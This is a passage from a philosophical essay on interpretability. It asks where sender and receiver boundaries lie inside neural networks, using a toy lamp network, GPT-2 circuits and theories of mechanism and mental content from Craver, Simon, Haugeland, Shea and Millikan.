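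Godfrey-Smith also argues that a simple, mechanical reader can usually get only simple information from a cue. For such a reader to use a complicated message, there normally has to be a sender that adapts to its readers, although he treats DNA as an exception. A linear probe is a very simple reader, so if it can recover a detailed plan from a network's activations, that is some evidence that the network has shaped them for readers of its own. The evidence is weak when the input already contains the same details in an easily readable form.

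Since Planer and Godfrey-Smith treat sender–receiver status as a matter of degree, we could try to measure how much each reader has shaped a signal. At any step of training, the effect of L4H11's vector v on the loss L divides exactly according to which component reads the vector first:

dL/dv = (effect directly through the output) + Σ_r (effect through reader r)

Adding up these effects over all of training would show which readers had done most to shape L4H11's weights. If most of the effect came through the five induction heads, they would be better candidates for receivers than the other heads that can read the vector. But we can't use this measure to choose between narrow and wide receivers, because the widest receiver includes every route by which the vector affects the loss and so always accounts for the whole effect.

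### Earlier and later stages

By Cao's standards, the best receiver is a whole policy (the complete system that turns observations into actions), because it can act in its environment and training rewards the results. But a signal inside a network can't pass to the whole network, because the signal is already part of that network. The widest receiver we can choose is everything downstream of the signal, and Planer and Godfrey-Smith require more of a receiver than being downstream.

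Dividing the system by time avoids this problem. Planer and Godfrey-Smith note that an earlier stage of an organism can leave marks for a later stage to use. They add that each stage of a person has a full set of beliefs and desires, unlike a person's spatial parts. The whole Sokoban network at one step passes activations to the whole network at the next. The later stage can take the board as input, make a move and respond differently to the same message if the board has changed. If training also carries the effects of later errors back to earlier steps, the two stages are co-adapted.

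It also matters whether anything reads the message. Godfrey-Smith says memory clearly fits the sender–receiver model when one process writes a mark and another later reads it. Many neuroscientists deny that the brain's memory works this way. They think experience leaves traces that change later behaviour without a separate reading step. A transformer seems to have both kinds of memory. The keys and values at earlier positions stay available, and later queries select among them, which is close to reading. The weights are traces of the training text, but no component looks them up.

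The words that a language model writes become co-adapted with its reading of them only if it later trains on text it has written, though in other respects they seem to be an even clearer signal between stages. They are passive and take few resources to produce, and the whole model writes them and then reads them back. But the first stage of training uses existing text, so it doesn't adjust what the model writes to suit its own later reading. It does co-adapt the internal messages between positions, which are the vectors that attention carries from earlier positions to later ones, because an error at a later position affects the weights that produced those vectors.

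| Requirement | Attention head | Layer | Circuit that reaches the output | Whole policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells signals apart (Viera) | Yes, in directions its weights respond to | Yes, if any of its components do | Yes, if it keeps the relevant connections | Yes, for inputs that change its actions |
| Competence (Cao) | Doubtful, because it needs later components to affect the prediction | Doubtful for the same reason, except perhaps in the last layer | Partly, since it can produce the right word but may not do so alone in the intact model | Yes |
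| Flexibility (Cao) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Separate mechanisms (Butlin) | Perhaps, if the signal enters through the keys and the act is copying | No, if the act is the layer's whole output | Probably, if detecting the signal and producing the word involve different parts | Probably, if the act is a move or a word |
| Co-adaptation (Planer and Godfrey-Smith) | Yes | Yes | Yes | With its own earlier stages, but not with a maze or text from outside |

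### Retraining one side and joining two networks

If training history doesn't settle where to cut, experiments on the finished network might. Researchers could freeze everything before a cut, reset the weights after it, and retrain only those weights. The new receiver would adapt to a sender that could not adapt to it. If the network did worse than before, the gap could show how closely the old sender and receiver had adapted to each other. A cut with a larger gap would then have a stronger claim to be a sender–receiver boundary. Retraining can also fail for reasons unrelated to the cut, so researchers would have to repeat it from several random starting points and compare it with retraining the other side of the cut.

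A full recovery would be harder to interpret, because the new network could behave exactly like the old one even though the same activations had been signals for the old receiver and were closer to cues for the new one. Someone who bases content on training history should accept that the two networks may differ in content, but anyone who thinks content must help explain present behaviour has reason to doubt that co-adaptation matters so much.

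Retraining smaller parts doesn't necessarily locate the receiver either. Suppose we swap the 0s and 1s in the lamp network's signal. We can repair the network by retraining only the relay to reverse the signal back, or only the controller to reverse its responses, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the receiver is the relay alone or includes the controller. If the relay had discarded information instead of copying it, a controller that depended on the relay could not have made the repair.

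Researchers could also join the first half of one network to the second half of another. Suppose two lamp networks work perfectly but use opposite codes: in one, 1 means that the sensors disagree, and in the other it means that they agree. The lamp is wrong every time if we join the halves directly, but right every time if we reverse the signal at the join. The failure confirms that each half had adapted to its own network's code. But we would get the same failure by joining the networks after the comparer, the transmitter or the relay, so it doesn't favour any of these cuts over the others.

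A join can be more informative when the networks divide the work differently. Suppose network A compares the sensors before the cut and sends one value, m, while network B sends both readings, w and d, and compares them after the cut. The join can apply only a linear translation, meaning a weighted sum of the incoming values plus a constant. We can connect A's first half to B's second half by sending B the values m and 0 in place of w and d. B then computes m XOR 0, which is m, so the lamp is always right.

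The opposite join fails because A's second half needs a single value that is 1 when the readings differ and 0 when they match. To give 0 for the readings (0, 0) and 1 for both (0, 1) and (1, 0), the translation has to be w + d, but this gives 2 for (1, 1). The difference between the two joins shows that A compares the readings before the cut and B compares them after it. Lewis's test needs this kind of fact about which side combines the inputs.

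But the successful join doesn't show that the signals have the same content. When the real readings are 0 and 1, B's second half receives 1 and 0, which would be a false report of the two sensors. The lamp still works because B uses only the difference between the two values.

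## Can rules for individuating mechanisms fix the boundary?

Joining two lamp networks showed which side of a cut compares the sensors, but not where to cut. Philosophers of neuroscience face a broader version of this problem when they ask which parts of a brain make up the mechanism for a behaviour. In *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021) describe a mechanism as a collection of things whose organised activities and interactions produce a phenomenon. Their main example is the roundworm *C. elegans*, which backs up when something touches its head. Certain sensory neurons, motor neurons and muscles produce this reversal, while other parts of the worm do not contribute.

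A mechanism's outer boundary separates it from everything that doesn't belong to it, while an inner boundary divides its components into the sender and the receiver of a particular signal. In the lamp network, the outer boundary encloses the comparer, the transmitter, the relay and the controller, and all four cuts around m lie inside it. A rule could therefore settle the outer boundary without giving a reason to prefer any of the four cuts.

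Most published rules concern the outer boundary. Kaiser's *The Components and Boundaries of Mechanisms* (2018) discusses five criteria for deciding what belongs to the mechanism for a given behaviour: natural boundaries, stability, the strength of interactions, mutual manipulability, and being a necessary part of some set of conditions that together suffice for the behaviour. Only the strength of interactions is obviously relevant to the inner boundary as well.

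### Changing the part and changing the whole

Carl Craver proposed mutual manipulability in *Explaining the Brain* (2007), and based it on what neuroscientists do in experiments. They damage or stimulate a part and see how the whole animal behaves, and they also get the animal to do something and record what the part does. On Craver's account, a part X is relevant to what a system S does if three conditions hold:

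1. X is part of S.
2. In the conditions that matter for the explanation, some change to X's activity changes S's behaviour.
3. In the same conditions, some change to S's behaviour changes X's activity.

The changes have to be ideal interventions, a notion Craver took from the philosopher James Woodward. To test whether one thing affects another, an experimenter must change the first without affecting the second by any other route.

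Craver also held that a component is irrelevant to a phenomenon if changing the component doesn't affect the phenomenon and changing the phenomenon doesn't affect the component. If only one of these changes has an effect, Craver and colleagues hold that the component's relevance stays open. But Craver had sometimes excluded components in such cases. Blood flow in the brain rises when people do cognitive tasks, and he excluded it from the mechanism because preventing the rise would not stop people from doing the task. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, argue from such cases that Craver needed mutual manipulability to be necessary for relevance as well as sufficient, because otherwise he could not say what lies outside a mechanism.

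### Can anyone intervene on a whole?

Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* (2016), raised a more basic objection. They use the example of a mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when something touches it. Cells at the base of the leaf release potassium ions, the pressure in the cells drops, and their tissue collapses. Suppose we want to show that the release of potassium is part of the mechanism by changing the plant's movement and watching the potassium. The argument against this goes as follows:

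1. The plant's movement can't change unless at least one of the activities that make it up also changes.
2. So anything that causes a change in the movement also causes a change in one of those activities.
3. The movement and the activities don't cause one another, because a whole and its parts are not separate enough to be cause and effect.
4. So the touch must affect the movement and the activity by two different routes.
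5. An ideal intervention on the movement may not affect the activity by a different route.
6. So nobody can make an ideal intervention on the movement that also changes the activity, and Craver's third condition is never met.

If mutual manipulability is necessary for relevance, no mechanism has components. One way out is to accept that parts and wholes cause each other, but then every mechanism contains causal loops between the two levels, and most philosophers in this debate reject that. Another is to relax the definition of an intervention, as Woodward later did. Baumgartner and Gebharter reply that this again makes the whole and its parts count as causes of each other, unless we add that a cause must come before its effect.

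They suggest treating the difficulty as evidence. An intervention is "fat-handed" if it changes several things at once. If every way of changing the movement also changes some activity in the leaf, the best explanation may be that the activity partly makes up the movement. Şerban and Holm summarise the later version of this idea, the No De-Coupling account, in *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments*. On this account, we infer that components make up a mechanism because this best explains why nobody can break the link between changes at the two levels.

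### Components between an input and an output

Craver and colleagues accept that nobody can intervene on a whole with respect to its parts, but they deny that neuroscientists try to. An experimenter who taps a worm's head intervenes on the input to the reversal. They therefore replace the whole's behaviour with a process that runs from an input to an output, and replace mutual manipulability with "matched interlevel experiments". The following results together are enough to show that X is a component:

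- **Inhibition.** When an experimenter supplies the input but blocks X's activity, the output changes or fails to occur.
- **Stimulation.** When an experimenter stimulates X directly, the output occurs.
- **Activation.** When an experimenter supplies the input and the output follows, X becomes active.
- **Matching.** X's activity is of the same kind in all these experiments, and its values fall in overlapping ranges.

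They explain the need for matching with one of the worm's touch neurons. Brushing the worm's head makes the neuron fire faster. Extreme stimulation can kill the neuron, but brushing the head can't, because it never makes the neuron fire fast enough. A similar mismatch is easy to produce in a network. When Yavuz set 12 neurons to zero, for example, zero was probably outside their normal range on questions about capital cities, so the effect is weak evidence that those neurons help distinguish one question from another.

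In the lamp network, we can treat a change from agreeing to disagreeing sensors as the input and the lamp coming on as the output. With the wiring fixed at c = 0, the lamp stays off if we hold m at 0 while the sensors disagree, and it comes on if we set m to 1 while they agree. If we leave m alone and make the sensors disagree, m becomes 1 and the lamp comes on. The transmitter is therefore a component, and the same experiments show that the comparer, relay and controller are too. The wiring must stay the same throughout. When c = 0, disagreement puts the switch up, but if we then put the switch up with c = 1, the lamp stays off and the controller seems to fail the test.

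According to Craver and colleagues, these experiments work because to be a component is to be causally between the input and the output. Critics complain that this gives up what was special about the relation between parts and wholes. *Rethinking interlevel experiments* argues that the new account reduces that relation to causal mediation, and Baumgartner and Casini make a similar point. They add that tapping the worm doesn't change the phenomenon, because the phenomenon is the link between tap and reversal. Changing that link would take something like rewiring the worm's brain.

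This complaint matters little here, since a sender and a receiver only need to be in causal order. Researchers can also make the kind of change in a network that is so hard to make in a worm. For example, they could train a language model further until it stopped copying repeated names, then see which components had changed. This intervention would not be ideal either, because the training could also change components unrelated to copying.

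### Where betweenness runs out

Other criticisms affect the outer boundary more directly. Matched experiments can show that something is a component, but failing them doesn't show that it isn't one. Craver and colleagues give two reasons why a real component might fail.

One problem is redundancy, which can hide a part's contribution when that part is disabled. If a surgeon removes one kidney, the other usually keeps the concentration of the blood normal. Similarly, disabling all three of GPT-2's name movers barely reduced its preference for the right name. Disabling a part can also exaggerate its contribution. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite a brain region in zebra finches. Suddenly silencing it stops the birds from singing properly, but after permanent damage they recover. The sudden change disrupts other regions, so its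 effect exaggerates what the silenced region contributes.

The other reason is that some components don't change when the mechanism works. A bicycle needs its bottom bracket, which holds the axle between the pedals, but pedalling doesn't change the bracket and nobody can drive the bicycle by stimulating it. L4H11's vector can look like a bottom bracket or like an active component, depending on which input we vary. If we stop GPT-2 from copying "Potter" by replacing the second "Harry" with another name, L4H11's vector at "Potter" stays the same, because later words can't affect earlier positions. If we replace the first "Harry" instead, copying also stops but the vector changes, so only this experiment detects L4H11's contribution at "Potter".

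Baumgartner and Casini doubt that a bottom bracket can be causally between the pedalling and the movement if the pedalling doesn't affect it. They find three meanings of "causally between". A component might have to lie on a causal path from input to output, it might have to lie on a path that influence travels all the way along in some actual situation, or it might only have to modify the influence from outside, as oxygen modifies the effect of a burning match. These meanings give different outer boundaries for the lamp network. The wiring affects where the switch goes, but the sensors don't affect the wiring, so the wiring belongs to the mechanism only if modifying the influence is enough.

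A causal path can also exist without any influence passing along it. Finasteride lowers testosterone, and a low enough level of testosterone makes hair grow. If the drug can't bring testosterone down to that level, it makes no difference to hair growth by this route. Baumgartner and Casini use a more complicated case to show that matched experiments can wrongly include a component:

- In contexts A and B, the output responds to the component, but the component doesn't respond to the input.
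- In context C, the component responds to the input, but the output doesn't respond to the component.

An experimenter who does the inhibition in context A, the stimulation in B and the activation in C gets every result that the account requires, even though the input doesn't affect the output through the component in any of these contexts. Interpretability researchers risk this mistake in practice because they often average results over many texts. Baumgartner and Casini recommend keeping the context fixed, blocking the other routes and then varying the input. Path patching comes fairly close, since it works within one sentence and holds the other heads at their original outputs.

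Even if we could solve all these problems, betweenness would still not fix the inner boundary. All four components of the lamp network are between the sensors and the lamp, but that doesn't make the comparer part of m's sender. We could apply the rule again to a smaller process, but the process from the sensors to m gives the wide sender and the process from u to m gives the narrow one. The receiver's boundary depends on the choice of endpoints in the same way. So we can always get the cut we want by choosing the right endpoints, and the rule gives no reason to choose one pair over another.

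Franklin-Hall, in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, shows that these causal facts do little to restrict the choice of parts. Suppose we divide a neuron lengthwise into four chunks to explain how it releases neurotransmitters. Exposure to neurotransmitters changes the first chunk, each chunk changes the next, and the last one releases neurotransmitters. Every causal claim here is true, but quarter-neurons are poor parts, and Franklin-Hall calls such a division a "carving error". A matched experiment wouldn't exclude them, since one could presumably block, stimulate and record from each quarter. We could also divide GPT-2 small's 12 layers into four blocks of three, and each block would be on the causal path from the text to the next word. Franklin-Hall argues that philosophers of mechanism want to exclude arbitrary parts but have not given a standard that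 does so.

### Weak links

Herbert Simon's near-decomposability, from *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), offers a standard for drawing boundaries. A system is nearly decomposable if the components within each part interact much more strongly with each other than with components of other parts. Each part then behaves almost independently over short periods, and over long periods it depends on the others only through their aggregate behavior. Simon's example is a building whose rooms have well-insulated walls but only thin partitions inside them.

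Suppose there are two rooms with two cubicles each, and one cubicle from each room touches the wall between the rooms. Heat passes between cubicles in the same room at a rate of 10 per hour for each degree of difference, and through the wall at a rate of 0.1. A temperature difference within a room shrinks roughly as e^(−20t), with t in hours, so it halves in about two minutes. The difference between the rooms shrinks roughly as e^(−0.1t) and takes about seven hours to halve. After half an hour, anyone predicting one room's temperature needs only the average temperature from the other room, not the temperature of each cubicle. This is a good reason to treat the rooms as parts and put the boundary at the wall.

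Near-decomposability doesn't determine where to cut the lamp network. The links from comparer to transmitter, transmitter to relay, and relay to controller each carry one bit, so no link is weaker than the others. Comparing short and long periods doesn't help either, because each component acts only once.

In a transformer, any component can affect any later one that can read what it adds to the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, this allows 9,504 possible links between pairs of heads in different layers. Most of these links may be weak, so the network could still be nearly decomposable. But the strongest links aren't necessarily between adjacent layers, so we can't tell from the layout which links are weak. Researchers can use clustering to look for weak links in the weights, but the result depends on how they measure strength. Wang's freezing experiment shows that copying depends on the cluster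 of thirty heads, but not that these heads interact more with one another than with the rest of the network.

Looking for weak links can also conflict with looking for communication. A perfectly decomposable system has no signals between its parts, so the best boundary by Simon's standard could be one that nothing important crosses. The Sokoban network, for example, depends heavily on what its path channels carry from one step to the next. The transition between steps is therefore a good place to look for signals, but it is hardly a weak link if we measure strength by effect. We can avoid this conflict by measuring strength by how much information passes, since even one bit can have a large effect.

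### Simple interfaces

In *Having Thought* (1998), John Haugeland holds that a component interacts with other components only through interfaces, which are points of contact where the relevant interactions are well defined, reliable and relatively simple. A loudspeaker, for example, meets the rest of a stereo through a cable that carries a simple electrical signal. If we sawed the stereo into small cubes instead, a huge number of different interactions would cross each cube's surface.

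Haugeland thinks that a person's brain and fingers may be too closely fitted to each other to meet at a simple interface. When someone types, the right nerve signals depend on the lengths, muscles and joints of their own fingers. There may be no general instruction such as "type an A" that a surgeon could redirect to someone else's hand. This is a reason for caution about co-adaptation. A sender and receiver need rules that fit each other, but if every detail of one depends on every detail of the other, Haugeland would count them as one component.

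All three links in the lamp network are excellent interfaces, because each carries one bit with two distinct values. Haugeland adds that a component contains no interfaces of its own at the same level. By this rule the wide sender is not a single component, since there is an interface between the comparer and the transmitter. That would favour the narrow sender and receiver only if a sender had to be a single component, but a sender could consist of several, as a government department does when it sends a letter. We can also treat the pair as one component in a coarser description, because the rule only excludes interfaces at the same level.

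The residual stream between two layers meets Haugeland's definition in being well defined and reliable, but not in being simple. In GPT-2 small, it has 76,800 numbers for a 100-token text. Some channels within it are much simpler, such as the one between the S-inhibition heads and the name mover L9H9, and this simplicity is a good reason to draw a boundary there. But even these heads meet the definition only if we ignore everything else they read and write, and whether we may do so depends on which interactions are relevant to the behaviour we want to explain.

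The simplest interface in a language model is at its edge, where it outputs tokens. GPT-2 selects each token from a vocabulary of 50,257, so each selection carries at most 15.6 bits. The model can recompute everything else it needs from the text. Haugeland's standard therefore supports a boundary around the whole model more strongly than one between any two of its layers.

### Dividing the work

In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), William Bechtel and Robert Richardson start from what a system does. Decomposition divides its activity into simpler operations, and localisation assigns those operations to parts. They present both as research strategies that can fail. The phrenologist Franz Joseph Gall used the simplest kind of localisation, assigning each mental faculty to its own region of the brain. More often, scientists find that several parts contribute different operations, and that the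 result depends on how these fit together. Bechtel and Richardson also discuss connectionist networks, the forerunners of current neural networks, in which it may be impossible to assign recognisable operations to separate parts.

Localisation can show that a decomposition is wrong. The switch position in the lamp network is w XOR d XOR c. We could describe the network as comparing the two sensors and then correcting for the wiring, or as combining one sensor with the wiring and then comparing the result with the other sensor. Both descriptions predict the same switch positions, because the order of the XOR operations doesn't affect the result. But one component computes w XOR d and none computes d XOR c, so only the first description fits the parts.

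This is progress towards an inner boundary, because it shows that the network compares the sensors before it takes account of the wiring. But the transmitter and the relay can still be classified in two ways without changing the account of how the network works. If we divide the work into comparing, conveying and correcting, the comparer is the sender, the controller is the receiver, and the transmitter and the relay, which both copy, form the channel between them. If we count copying as a separate operation, the transmitter and the relay can themselves be a sender and a receiver.

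The account of how GPT-2 small finds "Mary" is a more complicated localisation. It supports a boundary between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, since turning attention away from one name and copying the other are clearly different operations. But whole heads could be the wrong parts even if this division of work is right, because several heads can share the weight components that do a job. Detecting the repeated name and turning attention away from it could also be a single operation, and the sender would then be much larger.

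### Choosing the behaviour

We can apply all these rules only after choosing a behaviour to explain. Craver and colleagues point out that there is no mechanism of the worm as such, only mechanisms for the things it does. *Role functions, mechanisms, and hierarchy* (Craver 2001) ties a part's role to some capacity of the system that contains it. Kaiser adds that we identify an organism's parts by considering all its characteristic behaviours, but a mechanism's components by considering only one. An attention head is always a part of GPT-2, but it is a component only of the mechanisms for particular behaviours.

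The mechanism can change with the behaviour we want to explain, even when the network stays the same. If we want to explain why the lamp comes on when the sensors disagree, all four components belong to the mechanism. But only the controller belongs to the mechanism if we want to explain why the switch moves when someone reverses the wiring, because the comparer, the transmitter and the relay don't respond to the wiring. The signal m, which was central to the first mechanism, is then a fixed background condition.

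The same thing can happen in GPT-2. If the behaviour is preferring "Mary" to "John", the S-inhibition signals are essential. But Wang and colleagues measured the signals' effect only on the scores of the two names, so their results don't show whether the signals also help the model produce a name instead of some other kind of word. If they don't, they aren't part of the mechanism for producing a name.

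In *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (2009), Craver argued that when two mechanisms count as the same kind, and where one ends and another begins, inevitably depends partly on human perspectives. In *Functions and Mechanisms* (2013), he defended a similar view of functions, on which the effects we treat as a part's function depend on which activities of the larger system we want to understand. Neurons, for example, affect their neighbours through electric fields as well as through synapses, and the mechanism for the electrical effect cuts across the more familiar mechanism for synaptic firing. Some philosophers infer that if functions depend on a perspective, the levels of a mechanism must too.

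Realists reply that researchers' interests determine which question they ask, but not its answer. Researchers can choose to study how the worm reverses rather than how it digests food, but whether a given neuron is causally between the touch and the reversal is a matter of fact. In *Against Computational Perspectivalism*, Coelho Mollo defends a related view of computation. He argues that theories on which computation depends partly on an explanatory perspective are either implausible or not perspectival after all.

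A stricter realist might also limit which behaviours we can choose. If any capacity that interests researchers counts, doctors who study the muscle disease myasthenia gravis could say that one function of the acetylcholine receptor is to cause paralysis. We could avoid this by allowing only behaviours that selection favoured. For a language model, these would presumably be the behaviours that training rewarded. But training rewards predicting the next word in any text, and the mechanism for that is more or less the whole network. This gives us an outer boundary that doesn't depend on our interests, but it is too wide to help us place an inner one.

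I think the realist reply is right about the outer boundary, as long as the choice of behaviour includes the input, the output and the range of conditions. Mahale's results are not a strong objection, because the disagreement between circuits may show that the methods are unreliable rather than that there is no fact to find. The reply is weaker for the inner boundary. Fixing the behaviour of the lamp network determines which components matter and in what order they act, all of which we knew before we drew the four cuts.

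### One decomposition or several

Philosophers who write about interpretability disagree about whether a network has a single correct decomposition. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) criticise researchers for assuming that it does. Their examples are the hope of "carving neural networks at their joints" and the common view that it is a problem when a larger sparse autoencoder splits one feature into several. They argue that in biology, an activity that counts as simple at one level, such as a neuron firing, has its own mechanism at the level below, and that neither level is more real. They recommend judging a decomposition by how well it helps us understand causes, make predictions and intervene, and they expect different decompositions to suit different aims.

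Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, take a more realist view. They hold that each network has a unique ideal explanation of its behaviour on a given range of inputs, in terms of the structure it has learned. An explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate states match the network's activations at every layer, so predicting the right output isn't enough. By this standard, describing the lamp network as computing d XOR c is unfaithful, because no activation matches that step. But all four cuts around m use the same activations in the same order, so they are equally faithful. Even if the ideal explanation is unique, it may not include a division into sender and receiver.

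Hu and colleagues suggest treating the choice of parts as a hypothesis. Researchers should state the behaviour precisely, choose a kind of part, and check whether larger or smaller parts explain the behaviour better. They also distinguish between showing that a component matters, showing what it does, and showing how it depends on the others. One of their examples is a region on both sides of the mouse brain that prepares the animal's next movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly returned to normal. When they silenced both sides, the activity didn't recover before the waiting period ended. Each side can therefore maintain the preparation alone and restore the other.

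This experiment does more to settle a sender–receiver question than the general rules do, because it shows what passes between the two sides and when it matters. Researchers could use the same design on GPT-2's name movers and their backups, disabling each group separately and then both together. They would still have to decide that these two groups were the right parts to compare. Hu and colleagues accept this, and advise researchers to revisit the choice of parts when they know more. They note that features from different sparse autoencoders can be unstable while the larger subspaces that contain them stay the same. This stability is a reason to prefer the subspace as the signal, but it doesn't determine how many components belong to the sender or the receiver.

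| Rule | Boundary it addresses | What we must choose first |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual manipulability (Craver) | Outer | The system, its behaviour and the relevant conditions |
| Matched experiments (Craver and colleagues) | Outer, but only to include components and not to exclude them | The input, the output, and a context to keep fixed |
| Near-decomposability (Simon) | Inner, if some links are much weaker than others | A measure of strength, and how weak a link must be |
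| Interfaces (Haugeland) | Inner, though it can allow several cuts | Which interactions are relevant, how simple they must be, and the level of description |
| Decomposition and localisation (Bechtel and Richardson) | Inner, between operations but not within them | The behaviour, and how finely to divide it into operations |
| Layer-by-layer faithfulness (Ayonrinde and Jaburi) | Neither, though it excludes steps that the network doesn't take | The range of inputs |

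## If several boundaries remain, is the label relative, indeterminate or mistaken?

No rule for individuating mechanisms narrows the four cuts around the lamp network's signal, m, to one. By Zollman's test, m is a description if the sender is drawn narrowly and the receiver widely, and an instruction if the sender is drawn widely and the receiver narrowly. If both cuts are defensible, both labels could be true, or only one, or neither.

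### Labels relative to a cut

A signal's label might be relative to a cut, as speed is relative to a frame of reference. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h on a train going at 100 km/h is moving at 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground. Both figures are true, and neither depends on anyone's opinion. We can calculate the label for every cut, as we did for m, if we have the probabilities of all the network's states and a way of listing states and acts.

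In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) defend a similar view of agency, which they define roughly as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. They say an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They argue that we can judge whether a system meets each condition only relative to a "reference frame", a set of prior choices. For example, if a learning system contains a neural network, we have to choose whether the boundary includes all the network's layers or just the last few.

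*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of a perspective and not of the system. But a boundary is much like a physicist's frame of reference, and the passenger's speed depends on a frame without depending on anyone's perspective. The objection has more force against another part of the frame, the principle for deciding which goals are meaningful, because that principle is closer to an opinion about what matters. Abel and colleagues point out that without such a principle, even a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees has the goal of setting it to 20 degrees.

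In reinforcement learning, moving a boundary can change whether an internal value is correct. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, considers programs that process an image before a network reads it. We can count the processing as part of the agent or the environment without changing what the program does. Suppose there are two equally likely situations, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0, and the processing makes them look the same. The network predicts 0.5 in both. If the processing belongs to the agent, the right values are 1 and 0, so the prediction is wrong every time. If it belongs to the environment, the agent faces a single situation with an average reward of 0.5, so the prediction is right.

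These two assessments don't contradict each other, because they compare the prediction with different things. The same is true of m's labels. Suppose the transmitter makes a rare error and sends m = 1 when u = 0. Then m is false as a description for the wide receiver but satisfied as an instruction to the relay to output a 1. The labels conflict only if someone claims that m is purely a description or purely an instruction without specifying the cuts.

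Rathkopf, in *Neural Information and the Problem of Objectivity*, takes a similar view of amounts of information. He imagines an animal with a nerve cell that has separate states for bright light, dusk and darkness, which occur with probabilities of ½, ¼ and ¼. The cell's state carries 1.5 bits about the light. But Rathkopf holds that the cell transmits only 1 bit if the motor neuron that reads it can't distinguish the states for dusk and darkness. The figure depends on what the reader can distinguish, which is a biological fact. A real example is H1, a neuron in the blowfly's visual system that affects flight fairly directly. Researchers have estimated its information rate at 81 bits per second.

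Rathkopf accepts that if a neuron has several roles that experimenters can't easily separate, no single estimate will be final. Several components often read the same vector in a transformer, but researchers can separate them with path patching. They would then have several objective answers, but no reason yet to call any one of them the content of the vector.

The analogy with speed is weaker for explanation. Physicists can use whichever frame is convenient, but we assign content to explain what a system does, and some boundaries give labels that explain very little. If the relay is the receiver, m's label helps explain why the relay outputs a 1 but not why the lamp comes on.

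### Content without a receiver

Shea avoids choosing a receiver, partly because receivers are hard to identify in brains. Behaviour usually depends on several interacting internal states, and there may be no single part that takes them all in and produces the behaviour. If we treated each layer of processing as the receiver for the layer before it, the receiver's output would be another representation. It isn't clear that we could say when this output succeeds without already assigning it content.

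Shea's theory starts from the idea that correct representations help explain why a system deals successfully with its environment, and incorrect ones help explain its failures. For example, a rat sets off in the wrong direction if cells in its hippocampus misrepresent where it is. Content depends on the system's task functions (its robust, stabilised outcomes) and on a relation to the world that the system exploits to produce those outcomes. The relation can be a correlation, or a correspondence between two structures, such as the rat's internal map and its surroundings. Shea calls this pluralist view varitel semantics, and it treats the states that have content as real physical parts of the system.

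I think Shea has a good reason to reject the objection that the theory only moves the choice to the boundary of the whole system. The objection is that we could treat the last six layers of GPT-2 small as a system, since training has stabilised what they do. Their environment would then be the residual stream, and their signals would be about directions in it. But content has to explain success in the outside world, and half a network doesn't interact with that world separately from the rest.

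This reason doesn't rule out larger systems. Suppose a language model writes search queries and another program uses them to find documents. If the system is the model alone, a state that makes it write "Paris" directs a choice of word. If the system includes the search program, the same state may direct the retrieval of documents about Paris. The training score can help us choose between these systems. If the score depends on which documents the program finds, training has stabilised an outcome of the combined system. So Shea's theory does shift the choice to which system we consider, but we can partly settle that by looking at how engineers trained the network.

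Neander's *A Mark of the Mental* bases content on the producer instead. Sensory-perceptual systems, in this account, have the function of producing inner changes that are caused by the things they represent and are analogous to them. "Analogous" means roughly that relations among the inner states mirror relations among the things. The cheese channels fit this account well, because moving the cheese to a neighbouring square moves the pattern to a neighbouring point on the grid. This similarity might also extend the channels' content to squares where the cheese never appeared in training.

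But the producer has a boundary too. If the producer is the transmitter alone, its function is to respond to u, and m means "u is 1". If it also includes the comparer, its function is to respond to disagreement between the sensors, and m means "the sensors disagree". In both cases m is a description, but this tells us little about m, because Neander's account covers perceptual states and not instructions. To apply the account to goals, we would have to add something about effects.

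Shea and Neander also disagree about a standard example, the state that a toad's visual system produces when prey is near. *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation* (Orlandi, 2026) reports that Neander takes the state to represent a moving worm-like stimulus, while Shea takes it to represent a nutritious flying object. So even if we avoid choosing a receiver, we still need to decide which of a state's causes and uses determine its content.

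### A receiver chosen by history

Millikan keeps the receiver in her account but uses history to determine what its response is for. Shea explains her view with the honeybee dance. Bees that have found nectar dance in the hive, and other bees watch and fly off to forage. Two seconds of vertical waggling might mean that nectar is 400 metres away in the direction of the sun, because nectar at that distance and in that direction explains why flights after such dances succeeded in the past.

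The watching bees' response has several nested functions, including flying a certain distance, foraging there, getting nectar and helping the hive survive. Because every dance helps the hive survive, that function can't determine what a particular dance means. Millikan also looks for the least detailed explanation of past success that is specific to the signal. This explanation includes the nectar but leaves out the bees' internal mechanisms and constant background conditions such as gravity.

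If training had produced the lamp network, Millikan's rule about how much detail to include would favour a wide reading of m. The relevant facts would be that the sensors disagreed and that lighting the lamp was the right response. The relay's output would be a detail of the mechanism, even though the relay is the nearest reader. So history can help us choose between the narrow and wide readings if we accept Millikan's rule.

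It is less clear what training selects in a real network. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* points out that saying what counts as a selection process is not trivial. Natural selection acts on a population of variants, while gradient descent usually adjusts a single network.

According to Millikan, a learned state can get its function from the mechanism that learned it. Shea's example is a baby, Zeb, whose mechanism for recognising faces learns the pattern of his father Abe's face. The mechanism evolved to track individuals, so the new state has the function of tracking Abe. The same reasoning fails for a general-purpose mechanism that learns the song of a loon. The learned state could be for tracking loons, one particular loon or a pattern of sound, and we can't tell which from the mechanism's general function. Gradient descent is at least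 as general, since it only lowers the loss.

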